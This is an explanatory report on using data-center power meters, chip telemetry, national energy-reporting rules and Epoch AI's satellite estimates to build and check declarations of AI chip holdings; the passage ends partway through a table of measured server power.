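# Data-Center Power Metering and Accelerator Telemetry as Automated Compute Declarations

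## What a compute declaration contains and what meters and telemetry measure

A compute declaration lists the AI chips that a state or company holds, where they are and what it uses them for. Many proposals for international agreements on AI begin with one. Outsiders can count chips more easily than data or algorithms because developing a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips running for months, and a handful of companies design and make those chips. The precedent is nuclear arms control, in which states declare their sites and material and inspectors check the declarations. The operator runs the data center and makes the declaration, and the verifier is the outside party that checks it.

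A paper declaration is out of date as soon as the hardware moves. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that some parties had rented space in local data centers, imported graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual kind of AI chip) and later re-exported them. An inventory from the month of import would still list those chips, but the building's electricity use would have dropped on the day they left, or would never have risen if they had never been switched on.

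Nearly every data center already has an electricity meter, because the utility bills from it. Servers and AI chips also report their own power, temperature, clock speed, memory and utilization. These self-reported readings are called telemetry. A declaration feed would be a stream of readings from which software generates and updates a declaration without manual filing. Malaysia's planned law would be a step in that direction, because it would make data centers disclose both their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. According to The Vanguard USA, the technology site Tom's Hardware argued that it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power consumption alone. That is correct for a single reading of total power, and the arithmetic below shows why. Faster meters and meters closer to the chips provide more information.

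### The lines of a declaration

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech compute declaration that they think governments could set up within a year. States would report the data centers that house AI chips, identify and count the chips in each, and keep a registry of owners and locations up to date. Inspectors would visit to check that a random sample of the listed chips is present. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose a fuller declaration. Organizations would declare the large clusters they own and how they use them, including model weights, training code, training and usage data, and hardware utilization. A chip-by-chip registry is optional in their scheme, though it would make checking easier.

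Put together, a declaration would carry roughly these lines:

- the site and its location
- the operator, and the owner of the chips where that is someone else
- the chip models, and how many of each
- the power capacity of the site, in megawatts
- the use of the chips, for training (adjusting a model's weights) or inference (running a finished model to answer requests)
- changes since the last report, such as arrivals, removals and sales

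The operator of a data center and the user of its chips are often different companies, so the company that can read the power meter may be unable to declare what the electricity is used for. Colocation firms supply the building and the power, while their tenants bring the servers. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says that such firms in Malaysia may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing capacity, and that confidentiality agreements bind most operators.

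Some lines of a declaration are also more sensitive than others. Baker and colleagues consider ownership statements fairly safe to share, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Statements of use could contain a company's most valuable property, its weights and algorithms, so they want technology that lets a verifier test the information without taking it away. Power readings and utilization figures reveal much less, which is part of their appeal, but for the same reason they cannot supply the parts of the declaration that concern models, data and code.

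Both papers base their accounting on chips rather than electricity, which Baker and colleagues point out has too many other uses. Scher and Thiergart add that only a small fraction of the world's tens of thousands of data centers are likely to house AI chips, and that the narrow supply chain lets a verifier follow chips from the factory. They doubt that searching for secret data centers would work, except perhaps if the only sites of concern held more than 50,000 chips. A declaration feed would also miss secret data centers, because it covers only the sites where somebody has connected it.

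### From the grid connection to the chip

Suppose a data center holds 128 servers with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs each, or 1,024 accelerators (chips built for AI calculations). NVIDIA rates the H100 at 700 watts and its own eight-chip server, the DGX H100, at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts.

Electricity enters the site at the grid connection, where the utility owns and reads the facility meter. Power is the rate at which equipment draws electricity, and energy is the total drawn over time. One H100 running at its full 700 watts uses 16.8 kilowatt-hours in a day. Billing meters commonly record the energy used in each 15-minute interval, which gives the average power over that interval. The period over which a meter averages each reading is called its integration window.

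The operator usually owns the equipment past the utility's meter. Transformers and switchgear divide the supply among buildings, and then between the computing halls and the cooling. Submeters on those branches let the operator calculate its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. If the computing equipment in the example takes 1.3 megawatts and the whole site draws 1.7, the PUE is about 1.3.

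Cables or overhead bars carry the power on to rows of racks, and the distribution unit that feeds each row contains a meter. A row of eight racks with four servers each can draw about 330 kilowatts. A metered power strip at each rack would show up to 41 kilowatts, and some strips measure every outlet separately. A colocation landlord may own these strips and use their readings to bill tenants.

Inside the server, the power supplies measure their input power and send the readings to a small management processor on the main board, which the server's administrator can query over the network. The last measurement point is the accelerator, which has power sensors on its own board. On NVIDIA GPUs, the company's firmware and driver produce the readings, and the server's administrator reads them through a software interface called the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML).

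Each measurement point closer to the accelerators excludes more of the power used by other equipment. At full load, the accelerators in the example draw 0.72 megawatts, or 42 percent of the 1.7 megawatts drawn at the grid connection. The rest goes to processors, memory, network cards, fans, power conversion and cooling. Anyone estimating accelerator power from the utility's figure has to guess how much power all of these use.

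The chips also seldom run at full load, so their actual draw is usually below the 700-watt rating and varies with the work. Seven H100s averaging 500 watts draw 3.5 kilowatts, the same as five running at 700. This ambiguity underlies the Tom's Hardware objection. Even a perfect meter placed directly on the chips' supply can't resolve it unless the verifier knows how busy the chips are or can measure each one separately.

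A meter's sampling rate, the number of readings it takes per second, matters as much as its location. The rate is measured in hertz (Hz), so a meter that delivers one value every 15 minutes samples at about 0.001 Hz. A large training run alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, and its power draw rises and falls with this iteration cadence. To detect a one-second cycle, a meter must take more than two readings a second and average each over a short period, called the integration window. If a chip draws 700 watts for half a second and 300 watts for the next half, a meter that averages over whole seconds shows a steady 500 watts, however many readings it delivers.

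### How many chips, how much computation, what kind

People use these signals to answer three questions: how many chips a site holds, how much computation the chips do, and what kind of computation it is. An answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to another.

The number of chips is the question that a registry answers, and that power answers badly for the reasons just given.

The amount of computation depends on the model of chip as well as on the electricity used. Analysts convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing performance. An A100, the H100's predecessor, counts as about 0.32 H100s on the measure used in US export rules, and NVIDIA rates its server version at 400 watts. Three A100s therefore nearly match the performance of one H100 but draw up to 1,200 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. Because a megawatt-hour produces considerably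 less computation in an old data center than in a new one, an energy reading is a poor guide to computation unless the chips in the building are known.

A verifier may care more about this total than about the count. Scher and Thiergart describe how a data center could argue that it is complying with an agreement that limits training. It would record what its chips did, let the verifier confirm the record, and then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. An energy reading could help set an upper limit on those hours. A larger margin of error would raise that limit, and Baker and colleagues expect small deployments to fall within the margin of error of analog sensors. Their framework covers only "large-scale" use, meaning thousands of high-end chips over several months.

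Telling whether a chip is doing training or inference is harder still, because the two workloads can draw the same energy over a day. Any difference has to show in how power draw varies over seconds, or in other telemetry such as memory use. Scher and Thiergart think classifying chip activity from power consumption is probably difficult when a state is trying to deceive the verifier. They are more hopeful if the verifier gets temporary access to the code, since it could then record what known workloads look like on that hardware.

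### Who controls the reading

An operator can deceive a verifier in two ways, and a better meter addresses only one of them, falsified readings. The operator owns the submeters, rack strips and servers, can alter the software that collects NVML data, and can leave a rack out of the feed. To counter this, the verifier can install its own off-chip sensor, such as a clamp around a power cable. Baker and colleagues base two of their verification layers on external equipment of this sort. Alternatively, the chip could sign its readings cryptographically (attestation), but the reliability of those readings would depend on whether the operator can extract the signing key.

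The operator can also change the load instead of tampering with the meter. It can run pointless calculations to raise the power draw, cap the chips to lower it, or smooth out the power fluctuations of a training run. The verifier's sensor will then accurately measure a staged load. But staging uses electricity and chip time, while falsifying a log file uses almost none, so the verifier's own sensors have some value even where staging is possible.

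The utility's meter is good evidence in domestic regulation, because the utility has its own reasons to measure correctly and the operator cannot edit the records. Under a treaty, however, the utility may answer to the state that makes the declaration. Scher and Thiergart ask readers to imagine states that spend billions of dollars on evading an agreement, and such a state could also tell its grid company what to report. A meter that suffices for a tax office or an environmental agency may therefore be of little use to a foreign verifier.

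### Duties to report compute

For about fifteen months, the United States had something close to a general duty to report large computing clusters. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The interim threshold was a capacity of $10^{20}$ operations per second in a single data center with fast internal networking. That is around 100,000 H100s in 16-bit operations, or half as many in 8-bit ones, and the order did not specify which precision applied. The department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the proposal took effect.

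The US reporting duty now in force covers chip shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an export rule in effect since November 19, 2026, requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). Each report is due on the first business day of the month after a transaction, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An official could add up these reports to learn how many chips a company had received, but not whether the chips were still there or switched on.

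Part of the same rule comes closer to a declaration of use, because in a narrow class of cases it makes suppliers report a customer, a quantity and a purpose. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center, or a group of linked ones, will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems is exempt from the license requirement, but Katten notes that the supplier must then tell the bureau who the customer is, how much TPP it gets and what checks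 the supplier made.

The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when the training of a general-purpose model passes $10^{25}$ operations. The notice concerns the model and includes no inventory of chips or sites.

Malaysia's plan would produce the fullest declaration of installed hardware, but it is not yet law. The Straits Times reports that the duty to declare will cover only GPUs under US export controls, and that the government expects to introduce its data center bill in Parliament in 2027. The minister had not said whether operators must give chip models and serial numbers or whether anyone would inspect the sites. If declarations omit serial numbers, an operator could swap one chip for another of the same model without changing the declared total.

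Two American bills were also pending in late 2026. The Chip Security Act would direct the bureau to require location tracking for exported chips, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). The other, from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer, would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). With the server and PUE figures from the example above, 50 megawatts would power about 30,000 H100s at full load, while the export rule's 750 draw a little over one megawatt. The two thresholds serve different purposes, but a site could hold nearly forty times the computing power that the export rule treats as significant without having to report under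 the environmental bill.

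## Energy reporting laws for data centers in the European Union, the United States and China

The Barragán-Beyer bill would start at 50 megawatts, but energy regulators already ask much smaller sites for figures. The European Union's reporting duty begins at 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for about 390 H100s in NVIDIA's own servers. In November 2026 the US government proposed a survey that begins at one megawatt, or about 780 H100s, which is close to the 750 in the export rule. Officials designed these schemes to plan power grids and save energy, not to count chips. They had to decide who files, where in the building the meter sits and who may see the result. Anyone building a declaration feed would face the same choices.

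### The EU database

The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 obliges EU member states to make data centers report their energy use, though it exempts sites that serve only defense and civil protection. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report once their installed servers, storage and network equipment have a combined rated power of at least 500 kilowatts. Operators must file a separate report for each location, and on a shared campus each operator files its own.

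A return names the owner and the operator, the municipality, the type of data center and the month it opened. Most of the rest is annual quantities, and three of them bear on computing:

- Installed IT power, $P_{IT}$, is the combined rated power of the servers, storage and network equipment, in kilowatts.
- Total energy consumption, $E_{DC}$, is everything the site uses in a year, including fuel and cooling. Operators measure it where each supply enters the site, before the switchgear that selects between supplies, with a separate figure for backup generators.
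- IT energy consumption, $E_{IT}$, covers the computing equipment alone. Operators measure it at the uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), the battery-backed units that feed the servers. A site without a UPS can measure at its distribution units.

The PUE is then $E_{DC}/E_{IT}$. Dividing IT energy by installed power gives a ratio that a verifier would find more useful, the average load on the equipment:

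$$\text{average load} = \frac{E_{IT}}{8760 \times P_{IT}}$$

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The data center with 1,024 H100s from the earlier example has servers rated at about 1,300 kilowatts in total. If it reported 8 million kilowatt-hours of IT energy for a year, its servers would have drawn about 70 percent of their rated power on average.

Annual reporting in the European Union hides changes in installed power during the year, because operators report a weighted average. A site that held 1.3 megawatts of servers until the end of June and none afterwards would report about 0.65 megawatts, the same as a site that held 0.65 megawatts all year. Reports are due on May 15 for the previous calendar year, so a reading from January can reach the database sixteen months later.

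Operators also report server capacity, the sum of their servers' scores on the Server Efficiency Rating Tool, a benchmark that exercises processors, memory and storage. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a review of the first returns by EY, AIT and Borderstep, acknowledges that the metric may have been too vague to capture GPU-based servers. The capacity reported for an AI data center could therefore leave out nearly all of the computing power that a declaration needs to cover.

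The Commission can see every report, and each member state can see those from its own territory. Both must keep the figures for individual sites confidential. The public can see national and EU totals. Averages for a type or size of data center are public only if at least three sites have reported. Operators must keep records of their measurement points and devices for ten years. An inspector could use those records to find out which meters a past figure came from.

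In the first round of reporting, the consultants counted 770 reporting data centers out of an estimated 2,199, or 35 percent. Germany had 335 of them, Ireland had 18 out of an estimated 123 in the country, and six member states had none. The 35 percent is hard to interpret because the estimate includes sites below 500 kilowatts, which do not have to report, and the consultants had no source that would separate them out.

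The consultants also checked whether ratios such as PUE fell within plausible ranges, and judged only 76.8 percent of the returns reliable. Full-load hours, which are a year's energy divided by installed power and so carry the same information as the average load above, had the highest failure rate. About 31 percent of the values tested failed, often because they were below 50 hours or above 8,760, the number of hours in a year.

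A few bad entries appear to have distorted the published averages. The average site reported 17 megawatts of installed IT power and 15.5 million kilowatt-hours of IT energy, which implies that equipment ran at about 10 percent of installed power. The medians, 1.3 megawatts and 5.4 million kilowatt-hours, imply roughly 48 percent. Unit errors of tenfold or a thousandfold by a handful of operators would explain the difference better than widespread idle servers. The consultants suspect outliers or unit mistakes in other figures, and they proposed automatic warnings when an operator enters an implausible number.

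Some operators could not have completed the form properly. Colocation firms ran 54 percent of the reporting sites, and the consultants found that many of these firms lack access to their tenants' data or have contracts that forbid sharing it. The regulation allows them to collect tenants' figures through an anonymous internal channel. This would protect the tenants, but it would also remove the link between a customer and its load that a compute declaration needs.

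Later returns had similar gaps. The Uptime Institute (2025), a data-center advisory firm, found that 27 percent of facilities in the Dutch data, with 48 percent of the reported floor space, had reported neither total nor IT energy use. The firm's follow-up, *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026), describes the second reporting round as "compromised by concerns over confidentiality".

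In a draft of March 2026, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), the European Commission proposes using the database to rate data centers and issue them electronic labels, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Ratings give operators a reason to report their data, but perhaps also to make their figures look better than they are.

### The American surveys

In early 2024 the United States tried a compulsory survey of commercial cryptocurrency miners, but it ended within about a month. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, had estimated that cryptocurrency mining used between 0.6 and 2.3 percent of the country's electricity. It cited a rising bitcoin price and a cold spell that strained the grid when it asked the White House budget office for emergency clearance, which allowed it to skip the usual public comment. Miners were to report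 monthly for six months. The form covered each facility's location and electricity use and included questions about the mining machines, so it came closer to a declaration of hardware than the EU return does.

The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, and the mining company Riot Platforms sued in a federal court in Waco that February. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to invite comment before they send out a survey, except in emergencies, and the plaintiffs argued that there was no emergency. The judge granted a temporary restraining order. He counted the disclosure of proprietary information among the harms that he thought no later ruling could undo. EIA settled around the start of March. It withdrew the emergency survey, agreed to destroy the answers it had received and promised to follow the ordinary procedure if it tried again. The dispute was about that procedure,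 and no court decided whether the government may compel such reports.

EIA has moved more slowly with data centers. In March 2026 it opened three voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies there and asked each to report the energy use of at least one data center (EIA (2026)). In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) listed the topics as annual electricity consumption, on-site generation, floor area, cooling, PUE and "server metrics". To limit the work, the agency asked each company only some of the questions. Warren's office objected that the pilots covered only a fraction of the country's data centers and that companies were free to ignore them (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026)).

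The national survey is still a proposal. On November 27, 2026, EIA published a notice for Form EIA-872, an annual return from every data center designed for at least one megawatt of IT equipment. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency expects 1,400 returns a year, taking 12,200 hours in total, or about 8.7 hours each. It would publish only aggregate data. Comments are open until January 26, 2027, and the first survey would follow later that year and cover 2026. EIA has not published the questions, so the measurement points are unknown. The notice leaves open whether the survey would be mandatory, although the April letter promised that it would be.

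Congress and the grid regulators have also been working on rules under which utilities file the reports. Section 2114 of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would require new reporting on data-center load, according to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026). A Taiwanese summary of foreign press coverage, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), reports that Congress passed the act on December 1, 2026, and that the act requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, on which utilities report their sales. This is a single secondhand account, and the status of the act is uncertain. The same article reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate transmission, has approved a registry to which utilities must report customers of 50 megawatts or more.

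Utility reports would have the same limits as the facility meters they are based on, and would also omit electricity that a site generates for itself.

### China's online monitoring system

China already has something close to an automatic feed of energy data, though there is little official evidence that it covers data centers everywhere. The Energy Conservation Law classes organizations that use at least 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year as "key energy users" and lets the authorities add others above 5,000 tonnes. In 2017, the central government began extending to these users an online system that sends their meter readings to government platforms. Provinces run their own parts of the system, and Shaanxi issued a data-collection guide in *陕西省重点用能单位能耗在线监测系统技术规范* (2020).

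Electricity converts to coal equivalent at 0.1229 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, so 10,000 tonnes is about 81 million kilowatt-hours a year, or a constant draw of a little over nine megawatts. A large AI data center would exceed that threshold on consumption alone. Whether the local authority then connects the data center is a separate question, and the clearest documents on this come from Shanghai.

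In *关于做好2022年能源计量重点工作的通知* (2022), Shanghai's market regulator (上海市市场监督管理局) instructed district offices to report key energy users that fail to collect and upload their data online. The energy-saving authorities can then order those users to correct the failure or penalize them. The notice also scheduled reviews of energy metering at data centers.

Shanghai's economy and information commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会) subsidizes energy management systems that meet the conditions in its *上海市用能单位能源管理中心验收办法*. To qualify, a data center must use at least 2,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, which is a steady draw of nearly two megawatts. Its meters must be able to transmit readings, and its system must collect electricity, gas and heat readings in real time and have run stably for six months. The data center must also connect the system to a dedicated city platform for monitoring data centers' energy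 use. Industrial companies must connect all meters at the site boundary, 95 percent of those one level down and 80 percent of those at the third level. The subsidy covers meters, collection equipment and network lines.

These conditions apply only to those seeking the subsidy. 上海市经济和信息化委员会's inspection plan for 2026, *关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026), applies more widely. It includes computing facilities of 800 or more standard racks among the key energy users whose consumption inspectors will check. A Chinese standard rack is 2.5 kilowatts, so 800 racks equal two megawatts, about the same as the subsidy threshold.

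At the national level, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology inspects data centers. Its manual, *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (2024), covers how to calculate measured PUE and the self-examination that operators carry out before a review. The manual and the Shanghai rules are evidence that some Chinese data centers send live readings to a city government and that the ministry inspects the efficiency of others. It is unclear how many data centers are connected, how often the platforms receive readings and how complete the data are.

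### Which lines the returns could fill

None of the three regimes collects the number or model of accelerators. They differ mostly in how well they cover the other items in a compute declaration.

| Line of a declaration | EU database | US Form EIA-872 (proposed) | Shanghai platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and location | Municipality | Individual data centers; level of detail unknown | Individual connected sites |
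| Operator and chip owner | Operator and owner of the data center; no tenants | Unknown | Company that runs the connected system |
| Chip models and counts | No; the server score probably misses GPUs | No such question announced | No |
| Power capacity | Installed IT power, averaged over the year | Design capacity decides who files | No rating, but the peak load gives a minimum |
| Training or inference | No | No such question announced | No |
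| Changes since the last report | Differences between years | Differences between years | Changes in load, soon after they happen |

The EU's installed IT power figure is the most useful entry for estimating chip counts, because it describes the hardware and does not depend on how busy it was. A verifier who knew that a site contained only one model of server could divide the installed power by that server's rated power to get the number of servers. At a mixed site, the division gives a range whose width depends on information from outside the database. Epoch AI's estimates, covered in the next section, rely on such information.

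Hourly uploads would improve the last line of the table most. Suppose the site with 1,024 H100s draws a steady 900 kilowatts at its UPS and ships half its servers abroad on July 1. Its IT energy for the year falls from 7.9 to about 5.9 million kilowatt-hours, but the annual figure would be the same if all the servers had stayed and run a quarter less. In hourly data, the load drops by 450 kilowatts on July 1 and stays there. The verifier would know when to ask for shipping papers, and a registry could flag the change before the next annual return.

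Hourly readings would also make it harder to leave equipment out of a feed. The example site draws 1.7 megawatts at the grid connection and holds four rows of racks. Omitting one row from the reported IT energy would raise the apparent PUE from 1.3 to above 1.7. In an annual return, that could be mistaken for inefficient cooling. In hourly data, the PUE would jump when the row disappeared from the feed, with no change in the weather or the site's total load to explain it. An operator could avoid the jump by omitting the row from the first day, and the verifier would then need to know what PUE to expect from a building of that design.

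Hourly figures reveal little about what a data center is being used for. A load that stays flat for two months could come from a training run, cryptocurrency mining or a long queue of batch jobs. A load that rises in the daytime suggests people sending requests, but an operator can fill the night hours with training. Hourly readings are also far too infrequent to show the timing of a training run's iterations.

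Much of the equipment for hourly uploads exists. The EU regulation already provides for a software interface for filing and sets measurement points at the supply and the UPS. Many sites would have to add meters that transmit readings automatically, which Shanghai subsidizes. In the United States, the senators who pressed EIA for a mandatory survey wanted hourly and peak consumption as well as annual totals, according to devtake's *The US government is about to make data centers show their power*. EIA appears to be planning an annual form, since it has budgeted 8.7 hours for each return.

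### Who may see the figures

Operators object partly because an exact location helps an attacker, and partly because a site's capacity and efficiency give rivals information about its costs and plans. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, supports a rating scheme but asked the Commission for "a careful balance between transparency and business confidentiality" (DIGITALEUROPE (2026)).

Most of the data center companies surveyed in Texas were willing to share their figures with the grid operator, ERCOT, but resisted making them public. ERCOT sent more than 250 questions to over 400 data center projects during 2026 and promised to publish only aggregated results. According to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), 95 percent of the projects answered. ERCOT then asked for permission to publish individual answers on energy, water, noise and location,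 and by December 3 six projects had agreed. An ERCOT official thought that the GPS coordinates had deterred companies, and offered to publish only the county. The request was voluntary and companies could decline by not replying, so six is probably an underestimate of how many would accept publication.

The European returns complicate that reading, because the EU also promises confidentiality and its own consultants still found the response incomplete. Texas had more leverage over developers, who need ERCOT's grid and face a legislature with bills against data centers. One of the state's utility commissioners reminded the companies of this. In the EU, the form was new, several national authorities were late with their part of the work, and colocation landlords lacked the requested data.

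Utilities also have confidentiality duties. Colorado and California have allowed utilities to release customers' energy data in aggregate under a "15/15" rule, which requires a group to contain at least 15 customers, with none accounting for more than 15 percent of the total. A large AI data center can exceed that share in any group small enough to be informative, so its consumption stays hidden. Many developers also sign nondisclosure agreements with utilities. The AI Now Institute, a research group, proposes in *Oversight* that data centers publish their electricity use every month and that the federal government ban nondisclosure agreements from proceedings before utility regulators and grid operators. Its companion proposal, *Require Comprehensive Reporting*, would make projects name every company involved, including shell companies and end users, or lose their permits. This would identify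 who uses the chips, which none of the three regimes does.

The Barragán-Beyer bill takes a middle course. Reports would be public except for confidential commercial information, and the Environmental Protection Agency could fine an operator whose report is six months late, according to Broadband Breakfast. How much the public sees would depend largely on who decides what counts as confidential.

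A compute declaration can be less public than AI Now wants, because only the verifier has to see it. But American law could keep even the verifier from seeing answers to the EIA survey. The agency plans to collect them under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018, which lets officials use answers only for statistics and bars them from passing on identifiable answers for regulation or enforcement unless the respondent consents. A verifier would need the operator's permission to compare an operator's declaration with its survey return, so an agreement on AI would have to make that permission, or a separate data feed, a condition of taking part.

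Hourly data would also strengthen the commercial objection. An annual total doesn't show when a company began a large training run or how long it lasted, but a competitor could infer both from an hourly curve. A verifier could reduce this risk by accepting the data some weeks late, but would then take longer to learn that servers had left the building.

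## Estimating chip counts from megawatts: Epoch AI's data-center tracking

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates a site's power from the outside, without any declarations from operators. It then works out which chips the owner probably installed and publishes the result. Its latest totals cover 99 data centers with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overhead.

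### From satellite images to megawatts

According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, third-party databases and social media, and sometimes by accident, as when it came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers while looking into one of Meta's. It then checks satellite images for features that a warehouse lacks, such as rows of cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. Images from different months show when crews cleared the land, closed a roof or added chillers.

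The power estimate comes mainly from the cooling units. Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling has to be about as large as the computing load. Epoch compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that type, number of fans, fan diameter and floor area predict capacity well. It then calculates:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

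The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch multiplies the resulting IT capacity by the peak PUE, the ratio of facility capacity to IT capacity, to estimate the power of the whole facility. It assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence.

At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the images show seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model estimates 210.5 megawatts of cooling from them. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

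Permits also help estimate the power of sites still under construction. In the United States, backup diesel generators need air-quality permits, and the applications list the number and size of the generators. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak load, though at the largest AI sites it is increasingly likely to be much lower. Companies also publish power figures. Epoch had six estimates for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and chose 147.

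Epoch thinks that about 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Based on product specifications, its cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two, but the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the other figures the researchers had for comparison. This probably overstates the model's accuracy, because they had tuned it on some of the same data. Misidentifying a cooling unit causes larger errors. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious external cooling, although one building can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

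An operator has little control over these images, and nobody has to install anything. But the images show equipment that could cool a certain load, whether or not the chips have arrived.

### From megawatts to chips

If Epoch knows the type and number of chips, it calculates power from them, and it trusts that result more than the cooling estimate. Usually it has to work in the other direction:

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{chip power} \times \text{server overhead} \times \text{IT overhead}}$$

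The server overhead covers the processors, memory and fans around the chips. For NVIDIA's H100 server, it is the server's 10.2 kilowatts divided by the combined power of its eight 700-watt chips, or about 1.8. The IT overhead, which Epoch sets at 1.14, covers networking and storage outside the AI servers. For other makers' chips, Epoch uses one combined factor of 1.74, taken from an NVIDIA rack, so its counts of Google and Amazon chips depend on those companies building roughly similar machines.

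Epoch usually infers the chip model from its estimates of which company bought which chips, allowing one quarter between sale and installation. For example, it would assume that a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025 holds NVIDIA's B200, a successor to the H100. It then converts the chips to H100-equivalents based on their speed in 8-bit calculations. NVIDIA's headline speeds are doubled on the assumption that the chip can skip zeros in the data, so Epoch halves them.

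The chip model can affect a data center's computing power more than its electricity supply does. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has 818,000 H100-equivalents on 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Stargate Abilene has 1,019,000 on 824 megawatts, a quarter more computing power on a fifth less electricity. Google's chips will soon widen such gaps. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts that site at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts today and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts for the third quarter of 2028.

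### Colossus 2

The largest site Epoch tracks is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX's AI business. Epoch's latest estimates for it are 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* documents the evidence for these figures up to August 2026 and shows how much came from images and how much from the company.

In September 2025 the images showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts, but the site's gas turbines were not fully connected, so Epoch counted no chips. By October 19 the turbines appeared to be connected, and Epoch matched that date to the opening of the first cluster described in SpaceX's draft prospectus, the *S-1/A*. The prospectus lists about 110,000 GB200 processors (the B200 in a rack-sized system) and 210 megawatts of "compute power" for this cluster. Epoch took "compute power" to mean the power of the servers,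 added 14 percent for networking and storage, and recorded 239 megawatts and 278,000 H100-equivalents. A second cluster of 110,000 chips raised the site's total to 490 megawatts by April 2026.

Epoch recorded 946 megawatts for June 2026. SpaceX had said only that it expected the next phase to add at least 220,000 chips and over 400 megawatts, and Epoch judged from its images that the expansion had happened. The images showed enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power and enough generation for about 900. Both figures are below 946, but well within Epoch's usual error.

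Part of the gap may come from the extra 14 percent added for networking and storage, which SpaceX's figure may already include. NVIDIA's documentation rates the 72-chip GB200 rack at about 120 kilowatts, or 1.67 kilowatts a chip. SpaceX's 210 megawatts work out to 1.91 kilowatts a chip, about 14 percent more. Without the addition, the June estimate would be about 830 megawatts, much closer to what the cooling could support. SpaceX's figure for its older Colossus site is evidence against this explanation, because 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s matches NVIDIA's rating for the servers alone. The dispute is only about power, since the chip count at Colossus 2 came from SpaceX. The images provided the dates and a check that the count was plausible.

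An outsider would struggle to repeat that check exactly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its method but does not detail how to analyze the images.

### Rated and measured power

Epoch's formula uses manufacturers' ratings, which suits an estimate of what a building can support. A meter records the servers' actual draw, which is lower. For *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), Latif, Newkirk and colleagues ran several jobs on a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory and recorded its power once a minute from the rack's metered power strips.

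| Work | Median power (kW) | Share of 10.2 kW rating | Average GPU utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 | 18% | not reported |
| Image classifier, small batches | 4.68 | 46% | 36% |
| Image classifier, large batches | 6.26 | 61% | 77% |
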